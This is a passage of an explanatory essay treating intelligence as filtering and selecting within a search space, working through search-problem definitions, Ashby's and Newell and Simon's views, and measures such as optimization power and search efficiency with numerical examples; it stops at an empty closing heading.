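# Intelligence as filtering and selecting from a search space, and whether a best possible intelligence is well defined

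## Search spaces, rankings and the question of a best intelligence

One family of theories in philosophy and computer science treats intelligence as a kind of search. An agent faces more possibilities than it could check one by one, and it is intelligent to the extent that it finds a good one. The agent may be a chess program, a person planning a journey or a firm hiring an engineer. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, held such a view in the 1950s, as did Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who based a theory of human problem solving on it.

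Much of the theory's appeal is that it lets one ask "How good an option did she find, and out of which options?" One can at least outline an answer to that, whereas "How intelligent is she?" has no obvious unit. One can also ask whether some agent could find the best option every time, and so be as intelligent as anything could be. Asking that properly requires a few definitions, most of them from the study of search and optimisation.

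### The parts of a search problem

A driver crossing a city chooses which way to go at each intersection. Computer scientists call the driver's situation at an intersection a *state*, a snapshot of everything that bears on the problem. An *operator* changes one state into another. Here the operators are going straight on, turning left and turning right. *State Space Search*, a set of notes from the University of Texas, uses the example of board games, where the position on the board is the state and the legal moves are the operators. The notes also include a starting state and a set of final states, some of which may be undesirable, such as a lost game.

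Newell and Simon's list, quoted in the lecture slides *Uninformed Search*, consists of states, operators, constraints on applying the operators, and "control knowledge for deciding which operator to apply next". The first three describe the problem. On the search account, most of the intelligence has to be in the solver's control knowledge.

The *search space* is the set of options, states or plans among which the agent seeks a solution. The same problem can be described with different search spaces. For a single drive, the driver's search space could be the city's intersections, which number in the thousands, or the whole routes through it, which are vastly more numerous.

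People who work on optimisation often leave out the steps and describe a problem only by what there is to choose from. The encyclopedia article *Ant colony optimization*, on a method that imitates the scent trails of ants, writes such a problem as a triple (S, Ω, f):

- S is the search space.
- Ω is a set of *constraints*, the conditions that a solution has to meet.
- f is the objective function, which gives every member of S a number.

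A more general name for f is *evaluation function*, a rule that gives each option a value so that an agent can rank the options. Maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f, so we can choose whether high or low values are better, and from here on higher values are better.

Constraints divide S into options that satisfy Ω, called *feasible*, and options that don't. A route that runs the wrong way down a one-way street is in S, because one can draw it on the map, but it is not feasible. *Expressivity Limits in Quantum Walk-based Optimization* (2025) writes S′ for the feasible part of S and defines the task as finding the member of S′ with the lowest cost. *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026) separates hard constraints, which decide whether a candidate is feasible at all, from soft ones, which express wishes. A one-way street is a hard constraint, while a dislike of toll roads is a soft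 one, which a planner can handle by lowering the score of any route with a toll.

A search space can have more than one best option. The course notes *Heuristic Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimisation problems* distinguish finding the optimal value from finding at least one option that has it. If two routes both take 18 minutes and no route takes less, the optimal time is 18 minutes and both routes are optimal. "Optimal" therefore means "at least as good as every other option in the space".

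The other detail is the target. *Expressivity Limits* defines it as the best feasible option overall, while *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* defines it as the best feasible option the search finds after scoring at most M candidates. An agent can do perfectly well by the second standard and badly by the first.

### Exponential growth

Every searcher needs a budget because search spaces grow so quickly. If an agent has b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. Ten choices at each of six steps give 10^6, or a million, sequences, and a seventh step raises the total to ten million.

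Even modest problems can have huge search spaces. A driver with three ways to go at each of ten intersections has 3^10 = 59,049 routes, few of them sensible. A mechanic may work on a car with 1,000 parts, each of which is sound or faulty and is in the car or out of it. Each part then has four possible conditions, so the car has 4^1000, a number with 603 digits.

*Exhaustive search* means examining every option, and *Expressivity Limits* calls it impractical even for problems of moderate size. Quantum computers don't change this. Grover's search, a quantum algorithm, gets through N options in roughly the square root of N steps. A problem with 100 successive choices, each among ten alternatives, has 10^100 options. Grover's search reduces that to about 10^50 steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of choices. At a billion steps a second, the search would take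 10^41 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

An ordinary increase in speed helps less. With ten choices at every step, a machine made a million times faster can search exhaustively only six steps deeper in the same time.

Knowing something about a problem can greatly reduce the search without a faster computer. In the eight queens puzzle, the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Placing them one after another on any free square gives 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57 sequences to consider, about 178 trillion. Filling the board column by column, using only squares that no earlier queen attacks, reduces this to 2,057 positions.

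### A catalogue of 1,000 options

A much smaller example is enough for most purposes. A catalogue lists 1,000 options, each worth a different whole number of points from 1 to 1,000, and the agent must pick one. In terms of the triple, S is the catalogue, f gives each option's points, and Ω is empty because every option is feasible. The agent does not know the points beforehand, and the order of the options gives no clue to them.

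An agent that picks blindly gets 500.5 points on average. An agent that examines every entry and reads each value correctly gets 1,000, the maximum. Most interesting agents are somewhere between. If an agent only has time to examine n entries, chosen at random, and keeps the best, it averages n × 1,001 / (n + 1) points. That is 910 for ten entries and about 991 for a hundred. Examining ten entries therefore adds about 410 points over a blind pick, and examining ninety more adds about 81.

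The example is deliberately simpler than most real choices. Somebody has already decided what is in the catalogue and how many points each entry gets, and the agent reads the points without error.

### Speed, quality and a circular definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about minds that greatly exceed human performance in nearly every field. He sorts them by the way in which they exceed it. A *speed superintelligence* can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is, in the wording that Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, reproduce, "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". (He has a collective form as well, many smaller intellects working together.)

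Speed is easy to picture. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one. When a friend drops a teacup, the fast mind watches it fall towards the carpet for hours, and has time to order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers. At a million times human speed, a software copy of a brain would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

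Quality is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises Bostrom's idea as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks which humans in practice cannot. It need not be faster or better at the things humans already do. Bostrom explains this by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. The post uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, the last of which corresponds to quality.

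One complaint against Bostrom's definition of higher-quality intelligence is that it is circular. It explains the term as being "vastly qualitatively smarter", which doesn't help a reader who does not know what "smarter" means. The complaint seems right about the definition itself. The animal analogy does help a reader recognise higher quality, much as one can point at a colour without defining it, but it doesn't show how much quality a mind has or whether there is a maximum. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person running at ten times the speed would presumably find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten.

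*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a related complaint about the book as a whole, that Bostrom never gives a definition of intelligence "amenable to quantification". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that he moves between three conceptions: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An argument that holds for one of these may fail for another. The search account is closest to the third, and anyone who thinks that intelligence includes writing poetry or reflecting on one's own goals will find it narrow.

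One proposed fix is to define quality as the ability to solve vastly more complex problems. This definition avoids the circularity, but "complexity" still needs explaining.

### Quality as the value of what one finds

The search account offers another repair, which is to measure the quality of an agent's choices by how good an option it finds. In the catalogue, an agent that gets 990 points has chosen better than one that gets 700, and we can say so without using the word "smart". How long an agent takes to choose is a separate fact about it.

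Speed and quality are harder to separate when there is a deadline. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) doubts that speed itself has much to do with intelligence, because recognising patterns takes efficient and reliable retrieval from memory, and engineers can always add raw speed with more parallel processors. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) is less sure that speed and intelligence can be separated. If an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, only the pace of their interaction changes. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think before each decision, and its decisions usually improve. In the catalogue example, an agent that works ten times faster can examine a hundred entries before closing time instead of ten, which raises its average from 910 to 991, and an observer who saw only its picks might well call it more intelligent.

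Holding the number of examinations equal separates speed from quality. Suppose two agents can each examine ten entries in the catalogue. One picks entries at random and averages 910. The other has some idea which entries are worth opening and averages, say, 980. Since both examined the same number of entries, speed doesn't explain the difference, and it is reasonable to call that difference quality.

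Quality of intelligence is not just speed. With enough paper and time, a person could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, and so eventually compute whatever a better mind computes. But whatever quality the answers have comes from the program. Without a good program, the person may have to try the options one by one, which can easily take 10^41 seconds.

So the search account does seem to give quality a meaning of its own, and one that can be quantified. But "good" now means good according to some evaluation function, among the options in some search space, and the account by itself doesn't specify the function or the space.

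This matters for whether intelligence has a limit. The catalogue has one, because no pick is worth more than 1,000 points. *Can Intelligence Explode?* gives perfect chess as a similar case, since a rival can surpass a player who always makes the best move only in speed or in the information it has. If all intelligence were like that, it would have a ceiling, and minds at the ceiling would be equally good. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom does not claim to know how smart a mind can be, only that artificial minds can be much smarter than biological ones. The question is still open, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists "how smart machines can get in principle" among the relevant questions, while holding that even a mind far beyond the human level would face limits from physics and computational complexity. Some theorists have gone further and claimed that a most intelligent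 agent exists, at least as a mathematical object.

In a catalogue of scored options, the best choice depends on which entries the maker included and how many points each one received. If the maker adds a new top entry worth 1,001 points, an agent that always picks the old best entry is no longer perfect. If the maker changes the scores, the same pick may be a poor one. The catalogue example therefore leaves open whether there is a best possible finder, and in which search space it would be best.

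## Intelligence as filtering and then selecting

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) starts from the observation that answers are easy to produce. Any random sequence contains every answer if it runs for long enough, and a doodling child may happen to write a correct equation. If the equation has 13 symbols, each chosen from 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of a colliding molecule counts as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence of digits more than 100,000 times a second.

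The child is not a mathematician, because it writes false equations as readily as true ones. With training it stops writing the false ones, and so "becomes not more but less productive". Ashby thought that people wrongly admire geniuses for producing new ideas, when the rare skill is rejecting the bad ones. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can supply new ideas in any quantity.

Finding an answer is therefore *appropriate selection* from a set of possibilities. A child who gives the right answer in an intelligence test has selected one word from all the words they might have said. In a later essay, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby reserves the word "intelligent" for goal-seeking processes "that show high power of appropriate selection", whether in a brain or a computer.

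According to Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), stating a problem requires a *generator*, which produces candidate solutions, and a *test*, which determines whether a candidate solves the problem. A solver with unlimited resources could try the candidates in any order. Real solvers have limited time, so the order matters, and for them intelligence consists in making "wise choices of what to do next". A commenter in an online debate about the value of intelligence proposed dropping the word and speaking instead of the ability to search a large pool of strategies and pick one that ranks high.

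These versions all involve two steps. *Filtering* removes options, usually without examining each one fully. *Selection* chooses one of those that remain. For example, an employer filters by dropping every applicant who lacks the required licence, and selects by choosing one of the people she has interviewed.

### How much information a selection takes

Neither step can do better than chance without information. Suppose someone who knows the best entry in the catalogue of 1,000 options will answer yes-or-no questions about it. An agent that asks about one entry at a time needs about 500 questions on average. An agent that asks whether the entry is in the first half of the catalogue, and then keeps halving what remains, needs at most ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. After nine answers, it would still have about two entries left and would have to guess.

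Picking one object out of N takes about log2 N binary answers, or *bits*. Ashby gave this as the lower limit on the time a search takes, and noted that just writing the answer down takes the same number of binary digits. Picking one of 1,000 entries takes about 10 bits, of which filtering the list down to 50 takes 4.3 and selecting one of the 50 takes 5.6. The reference site Principia Cybernetica gives Ashby's limit as one reading of his "law of requisite variety", and adds that too little information leads to arbitrary decisions, while any surplus might be wasted.

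Newell and Simon point out that if a problem's solutions are scattered at random, no solver can be more intelligent than another at finding them, only luckier. For intelligence to make a difference, the search space must have some pattern, and the solver must be able to detect that pattern and act on it. For instance, nobody can usefully filter the original catalogue by page number.

In one of Ashby's examples, a man who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby called this amplification, and he used it to argue that a machine can do more selecting than its designer did in building it. The example is consistent with the limit because the secretary gets the extra bits from the directory. It also shows that the amount of selection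 depends on the set one chooses from, since the man and his secretary both selected Green.

### Two ways to lose points

Suppose now that every catalogue entry has a one-line description, and that the agent uses the descriptions to cut the 1,000 entries to 50. The best of the 50 is worth 990 points. The agent looks at them more closely and picks one worth 940. Its shortfall of 60 points has two parts:

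1,000 − 940 = (1,000 − 990) + (990 − 940) = 10 + 50

The agent lost 10 points in filtering, by discarding every entry worth more than 990, and 50 points in selection, by not picking the best entry it had kept. Neither loss can be negative, because the best of the 50 is never worth more than the best of the 1,000, and the agent's pick is never worth more than the best of the 50.

The filter did barely better than chance, even though it lost only 10 points. If the agent had kept 50 entries at random, the best of them would have been worth about 981 on average. Selection hardly matters after good enough filtering. For example, a perfect filter would have kept the top 50 entries, worth 951 to 1,000, and a random pick from those would average 975.5, well above the 940 that our agent got by looking closely.

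The agent can't tell from the split which step to improve, because the steps affect each other. A looser filter that keeps 200 entries will usually lose fewer points, but an agent with time to examine only 50 of them may lose more in selection than it saved in filtering.

Filtering errors are also harder to notice. An agent that selected badly still has the better option among the entries it kept and can look again. If it filtered out the best option, it can't discover the mistake by examining those entries. An employer can compare the people she interviewed, but she rarely hears what became of the applicants whose letters she threw away.

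### Safe and risky filters

A filter is *safe* if it always leaves at least one optimal option, and *risky* if it may discard every optimal option. The best-known safe filter is *alpha-beta pruning*, which chess programmers began to use around 1958.

In a two-player game, a move is worth only what the opponent's best reply leaves. Suppose White can play A or B, Black has three replies to each, and a program scores the outcomes from White's side. The replies to A leave White with 5, 7 and 9. Black would choose the reply that leaves 5, so A is worth 5. The first reply to B that the program examines leaves White with 3. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 3, and the program can reject B without examining the other two replies.

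Alpha-beta skips only positions that cannot affect the result, so it finds a move exactly as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find, though errors in the scores affect both searches equally. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. With b moves at each of d turns, a full search scores b^d final positions. If the program always looks at the best move first, alpha-beta scores only about b^(d/2), or exactly 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. With ten moves at each of six turns, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million. With this ordering, the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, because it has to consider all of White's alternatives but needs only one good answer to each.

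Alpha-beta saves nothing when it examines the moves in an unlucky order. If the program in the example had looked at B first, it would have scored all six outcomes. So even a filter that never discards the answer works well only when something else already provides a fair guess at the answer.

A rule of thumb can save much more. "Ignore any move that gives up the queen for a lesser piece" is usually good advice, but sometimes a queen sacrifice wins the game, and a program with this rule will never find it. Strong players take this kind of risk. According to Newell and Simon, grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, whereas some chess programs of the 1970s explored a million or more. Grandmasters looked about as far ahead as the programs, but considered far fewer moves at each step.

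Newell and Simon therefore doubted that brute force would ever produce good chess, although they knew of no theoretical reason why it couldn't. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, proved them wrong in 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A lot of search can evidently make up for weaker filtering, at least in a game with about 30 or 40 possible moves per turn.

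### Filters in a cube puzzle

Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, measured what several filters contribute to solving one puzzle. The Soma Cube consists of seven pieces, each built from three or four small cubes, which fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. It has 240 solutions, if one ignores rotations and reflections. The researchers scored each solver by its *effective branching factor* b*, which they calculated from N, the number of partial assemblies (or *nodes*) that the search produced:

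1 + b* + (b*)² + … + (b*)⁶ = N

In other words, b* is the number of choices at each step in a perfectly regular search of the same size.

Their simplest solver put pieces at random into any free space and, whenever it got stuck, went back to the last arrangement with untried moves. Its b* was 9.52, which corresponds to about 830,000 nodes by the equation.

The researchers then required the solver to cover the cells of the cube in a fixed order, starting from a bottom corner. This reduced b* to 6.89, or about 125,000 nodes, less than a sixth as many as before. The fixed order loses no solutions, since some piece must eventually cover each cell. It removes repetition, because without it a solver can build the same finished cube in 7! = 5,040 different orders. In another version, the solver filled the bottom layer first, as gravity more or less forces a person at a table to do.

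Another addition made the solver reject any arrangement with an enclosed hole of one or two cells. This filter is safe too, because every piece has at least three cubes and so can't fit in the hole. A further solver counted the legal placements for every empty cell and filled the cell with the fewest first. This only changes the order of work, but it exposes dead ends quickly because a cell with no legal placement is always chosen next.

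The last addition was a table of *landmarks*. Before the search began, a program worked out how many complete solutions could be reached from each of various partial assemblies. It stored the promising assemblies and the dead ends, so that the solver could jump straight to the promising ones and avoid the dead ends.

Hole-pruning and landmarks brought the largest improvements over the random solver, and the solver with landmarks had the lowest b*. But b* doesn't include the time spent preparing the table. Kardeş and colleagues found that storing more landmarks made the search shorter and the preparation longer. The preparation might take more time than it saves on a single cube, but it would soon save time overall for someone solving thousands. The researchers liken landmarks to the chunks that expert players memorise, though they tested only programs.

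### Answers with hardly any search

Some ways of getting an answer don't look like search. To solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, one could try numbers until one fits, but a schoolchild subtracts 2x and then 3 from both sides, divides by 3 and gets x = 4. Newell and Simon discuss an equation of this type and describe its solution as a search tree with a single branch at every step. The child searches far less than someone who tries numbers, and acts more intelligently. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence, and that a problem is a problem because solving it unintelligently would take a large search.

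Nobody solves the equation by listing every number except 4 and rejecting each one, even though the rules of algebra can be said to filter those numbers out. This is evidence against the search account as a description of how a solver thinks. The account can still hold as a claim about results, that an intelligent procedure reliably picks a good option from a set where a blind one would often fail to. That weaker claim is enough for measuring the quality of a choice.

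A lookup table is a harder case. Suppose an agent has a note that reads "entry 417 is worth 1,000 points". It picks the best entry in the catalogue at once, and if we judge by the pick alone, no agent could do better. Most people would hesitate to call this intelligence. Ashby's information limit gives part of an answer, since somebody had to find out which entry was best, and the note only stores the result. The note is also useless if the maker of the catalogue reshuffles the points, whereas an agent that can search will find the new best entry. A table that covered every case would avoid this problem, but chess alone has more than 10^40 positions, far too many to write down.

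Stored answers are still a large part of human skill. Newell and Simon report that a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns, each with a suggested response. We don't usually think less of the master for relying on these. It seems more reasonable to judge an agent over a range of problems, including some it hasn't seen before, than to rule out any particular way of solving them.

*Gradient methods*, a third case, work on options that vary smoothly, such as the shape of a wing. They measure which direction improves the value and move that way. Suppose option x is worth 1,000 − (x − 7)² points. At x = 0 the slope is 14, so the value rises to the right. Because this curve has a single peak, every option to the left of 0 is worse than x = 0, and one measurement has ruled out half of an infinite line. A few more steps uphill lead to the peak at x = 7. On a curve with several peaks, the same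 method may end on a lower one, so it risks filtering out the best option.

Ashby thought that this kind of smoothness was common in nature and made many searches far shorter than the exponential estimate. Aircraft designers can approach the best design fairly directly as long as an aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly with its dimensions, but they have to work harder near the critical speeds where it changes abruptly. In chess, moving a rook by one square may change everything, so Ashby warned that the game was a poor test of what a mechanical brain could do.

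### Planning without listing plans

The AI researcher John Wentworth objects to a common picture of search, in which one produces whole candidate plans and throws out the bad ones. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, he describes somebody who plans a trip to the grocery store without ever comparing complete plans. She looks for a free slot first because her calendar is nearly full, and she leaves the choice of store for later because there are a dozen nearby. She has to take frozen food straight home, so the end of the day is the best time to go.

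Wentworth is right that people seldom plan by generating whole plans and discarding them. But his example fits filtering fairly well, because once the shopper settles on Thursday evening, she rules out every plan for any other time without listing any. Ashby had described an extreme case of this. A problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, has 10^2000 combinations. If one can settle each component separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one trial per second, they take little more than a day.

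The example counts against treating filtering and selection as two stages that an agent goes through once. The shopper selects a time, that choice filters the stores, and she then selects a store. A real plan may contain hundreds of such rounds, each with a smaller problem inside it. One could still calculate the shortfall for every round, but the shortfalls wouldn't simply add up, because a poor choice of time changes which stores are good.

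Wentworth also describes a general way of producing filters, called *problem relaxation*. The planner ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses its solution as a guide to the full one. Somebody looking for the shortest drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can begin by ignoring the roads and considering only straight-line distances. The coastal motorway route is about 1,140 miles long. Salt Lake City is about 690 miles from Los Angeles by road, and about another 690 from Seattle in a straight line. Every route through Salt Lake City is therefore at least 1,380 miles long, so the driver can rule them all out without looking at any roads beyond the city. This filter is safe because no road is shorter than a straight line. It is riskier for a shopper to choose the time of a trip before considering anything else, since the only store open at that time, such as Thursday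 evening, may not have what they need.

### Where a filter gets its knowledge

A critic may reply that all this explains intelligence by assuming it. A good filter keeps the relevant options and drops the rest, but recognising what is relevant looks like the ability we wanted to explain. If the agent uses another procedure to choose good filters, we would then have to explain how that procedure recognises them.

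The usual answer is that earlier searches produced the filter. Ashby gives the example of a gardener who wants the stones out of his soil. The gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates thousands of stones without any understanding of them. The landmarks in the cube puzzle are similar. A program worked out beforehand how many solutions each position leads to, so the solver that uses the landmarks seems to have a feeling for promising positions. Evolution may have given animals their filters in much the same way, since those that ignored the wrong things tended to die.

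For the answer to work, the chain of earlier searches has to end in something that needs no sense of relevance. The *homeostat*, a machine Ashby had built, shows how it could. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its settings, drawing from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations, and it stopped once they settled. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would succeed, and nothing in the machine distinguished likely settings from unlikely ones, so it relied only on blind variation and a test. He saw a close formal similarity between this process and natural selection.

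I think this answers the charge of circularity. But a filter learned from past searches helps only to the extent that new problems resemble old ones. Ashby imagines a board on which only some squares are acceptable. If the acceptable squares are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials to find one. If they are grouped in certain quarters of the board, a searcher who knows this needs about 2.4, because they can move to another quarter after two bad squares in a row. The same habit might not save any trials on a board arranged differently.

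New problems may also require a new idea of what is relevant. Newell and Simon discuss a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, and ask whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement is much slower than noticing that the missing corners have the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. The question doesn't mention colour, so a solver has to think of it before it can filter anything out. Newell and Simon concede that the quick solution may only have moved the search from possible solutions to possible ways of representing the problem.

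In Principia Cybernetica's entry *Intelligence*, the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff defines intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and then choose well among the things distinguished. He thinks that Ashby attended mostly to choosing, and that intelligence tests with a fixed list of answers have the same bias, since whoever wrote the test has already drawn the distinctions. A person who takes such a test gets no credit for thinking of a better answer that isn't on the list.

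## Measures of how well a search was done

Measures of search compare the agent with a *baseline*, such as the options a blind search might have picked or the effort it would have needed. They need a baseline because a score alone isn't enough to judge a pick. In the catalogue of 1,000 options, a pick worth 990 points is a good one, but if the maker multiplied every score by five, the same pick would be worth 4,950 points and would be no better. We also can't compare 990 points in one catalogue with 990 in another.

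### Optimization power

In *Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measures an outcome by how rarely a random choice would do as well. He counts the options that rank at least as high as the one the agent got, and divides by the size of the space:

optimization power = −log2 (options at least as good ÷ all options)

In the catalogue, 11 entries are worth 990 points or more, so picking the 990-point entry scores −log2(11/1,000) = 6.51 bits. Picking the best entry scores −log2(1/1,000) = 9.97 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. The formula uses only the ranking, so multiplying all the points by five doesn't change the number of bits. If the options vary continuously, one cannot count them and must first decide how much weight to give each region of the space.

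Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a car, so the Corolla scores an enormous number of bits and counts as highly optimized. It is still not optimal, because some arrangements would make a faster or safer car.

The score for a single outcome includes luck. An agent choosing at random picks the best catalogue entry about once in a thousand tries, scoring the full 9.97 bits. Over many tries it averages about 1.4 bits, so an agent has to beat that figure repeatedly to show any skill.

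To apply the measure, we also need to know what the agent wants. The economist Robin Hanson commented that almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of preferences. An agent that picks entry 212 for no reason scores 9.97 bits if we assume that it wanted entry 212. Yudkowsky replied that we should ascribe preferences to something only when they help us predict it. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue can't foresee its moves but can confidently predict that it will win, so describing it as trying to win is useful. Assuming that the agent wanted entry 212 is not useful if it picks a different entry next time.

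Uncertainty adds another difficulty, because the observer has to rank plans by how well they are likely to turn out. Suppose an investor buys shares in a company that seems to be failing, because she knows it is about to win a large order. An outsider who doesn't know about the order will rank her plan low and underestimate her. Yudkowsky advises watching for agents that keep doing better than the observer expected.

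### The share of alternatives that would have done no better

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) studies how to give each program in a system of many learning programs a goal that makes the whole system do well. The programs might, for example, direct traffic through a communication network. The paper defines a program's *intelligence* at a given moment as the fraction of its possible states that would have left it no better off if the rest of the system had stayed the same. For a list of equally weighted options, this is the fraction of options that are no better than the chosen one, counting the chosen one.

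They did not use the value a program achieves as its score, for two reasons. Rescaling the values would change the score, and a program may do badly because of what the other programs did. If every road is jammed, a driver who takes the least jammed one has chosen as well as she could, and this measure gives her a perfect 1.

| Points of the pick | Share that would have done no better | Optimization power |
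|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.500 | 1.00 bits |
| 900 | 0.900 | 3.31 bits |
| 990 | 0.990 | 6.51 bits |
| 999 | 0.999 | 8.97 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 9.97 bits |

Both measures depend only on rank, so they always put two picks from this catalogue in the same order. They differ most near the top, where going from 999 to 1,000 points adds a whole bit of optimization power but only 0.001 to the share. The best option always scores 1 on the share measure, but its optimization power rises with the size of the space, from 1 bit for the best of two options to about 30 bits for the best of a billion.

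When every member of a system has a perfect share of 1, the system is in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The overall outcome can still be poor. For example, two petrol stations that have cut their prices to the minimum may each gain nothing by raising prices alone, though both would earn more if they raised them together.

The share also depends on which alternatives one counts. Wolpert and Tumer mention several possibilities, including all the actions open to the agent and only those it actively considers. A chess player who considers three moves and plays the best of them scores 1 on the narrower count, even if a fourth move would have won immediately. The narrower count leaves out what the player lost by filtering out better moves. Like optimization power, the measure includes luck. Wolpert and Tumer accept this deliberately because they want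 to judge behaviour without asking what produced it.

### The cost of a blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, want to compare the intelligence of living things, including those without brains. They describe a problem by its states, operators, constraints and evaluation function, and specify how much time or energy each operator takes. They also include a *horizon*, the number of steps the organism looks ahead.

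Their measure, *search efficiency* or K, compares the average cost of reaching a goal state by blind search with the average cost to the agent:

K = log10 (cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

The blind searcher moves at random, under the same constraints as the agent and using the same resources per move. An agent that does no better than chance has K = 0, and each increase of 1 in K means that the agent reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources.

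Suppose the goal in the catalogue is to find the best entry. A searcher that opens entries at random, without remembering which ones it has opened, needs 1,000 openings on average. If an agent's filter lets it find the best entry in ten openings, K = log10(1,000/10) = 2. If the random searcher can remember which entries it has opened, it needs about 500 openings, and the same agent's K drops to 1.7.

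K measures how efficiently an agent reaches a goal, while optimization power measures how high the outcome ranks. An agent that opens all 1,000 entries and takes the best gets 9.97 bits but has K = 0. If the goal is only to find an entry worth more than 900 points, a blind searcher needs ten openings on average. An agent that goes straight to the 901-point entry then has K = 1 but gets only 3.32 bits. It searched more efficiently than the first agent but found a worse entry. If quality means the value of what an agent finds, optimization power comes closer to measuring it than K does.

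### An amoeba and a flatworm

*Dictyostelium* is a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell 100 micrometres, or about ten cell lengths, from a patch of food. They estimate that a blind search takes L²/D, where L is the distance to the food and D describes how quickly randomly crawling cells spread out. With D at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 17,500. They estimate that a cell following the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so K is log10(17,500/100), or about 2.2.

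Both times are rough estimates. L²/D is about how long a random crawler takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction, usually the wrong one, so finding the food should take longer. The 100 seconds for the amoeba looks too short. According to the same paper, the cell pushes out a foot about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. At that pace it would need about 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, and K would be about 1.5, which is still far better than chance.

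The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* can regrow its head. In earlier experiments, barium chloride in the water destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within 72 hours. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated barium, and about 2,700 of their genes were more active or less active than usual. Flatworms rarely meet barium in nature, so their cells apparently had to find a new combination of gene settings.

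For the baseline, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm must change exactly ten of these 2,700 genes together. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten genes. If 100,000 stem cells each try a new set every 30 hours, they need about 6 × 10^27 seconds to try them all. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, which gives a K of about 21. (The paper also describes this as a ten-billion-fold saving, but that would be a K of 10.)

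Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline very conservative. In one respect it is, since the blind searcher has to choose only among genes that turned out to be involved. But the baseline also treats a single set of ten genes as the only solution, and nobody knows how many sets would work. If a million did, the blind search would be a million times shorter and K would be about 15. Other assumptions move K even further:

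| Assumption about the blind search | K |
|---|---|
| Ten genes out of 2,700, one working set | 21 |
| Ten genes out of 2,700, a million working sets | 15 |
| Five genes out of 2,700, one working set | 9 |
| Ten genes out of all 138,026 listed for the worm, one working set | 38 |

The worm's performance has little effect on K by comparison. It presumably spent much of the 37 days growing the head rather than finding the right genes. Even if it had found them on the first day, and we counted only that day, K would rise by just 1.6. The figure of 21 therefore comes mostly from the assumed baseline.

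The worm may not be searching at all. Barium may set off a general stress response that the worm's ancestors evolved. If so, the search would have happened during evolution, and the worm would be using a stored answer, like an agent with a note of the best catalogue entry. K would be the same whether the worm searched or used a stored answer.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search, and that it changes with the choice of search space. In brain tissue with 10,000 neurons, for example, a blind search could search through connection strengths, firing rates or exact spike sequences, and the choice changes the size of the space by orders of magnitude. They consider it an advantage of K that researchers have to state such choices openly.

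That is an advantage, but it doesn't make an amoeba's K comparable with a flatworm's, and K is meant to put such different organisms on one scale. Comparing two agents in the same space is safer, because the effort a blind search would take cancels out when one K is subtracted from the other. But then the comparison doesn't need a blind search, and it shows only that one agent reached the goal with less effort than the other.

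### Padding the catalogue

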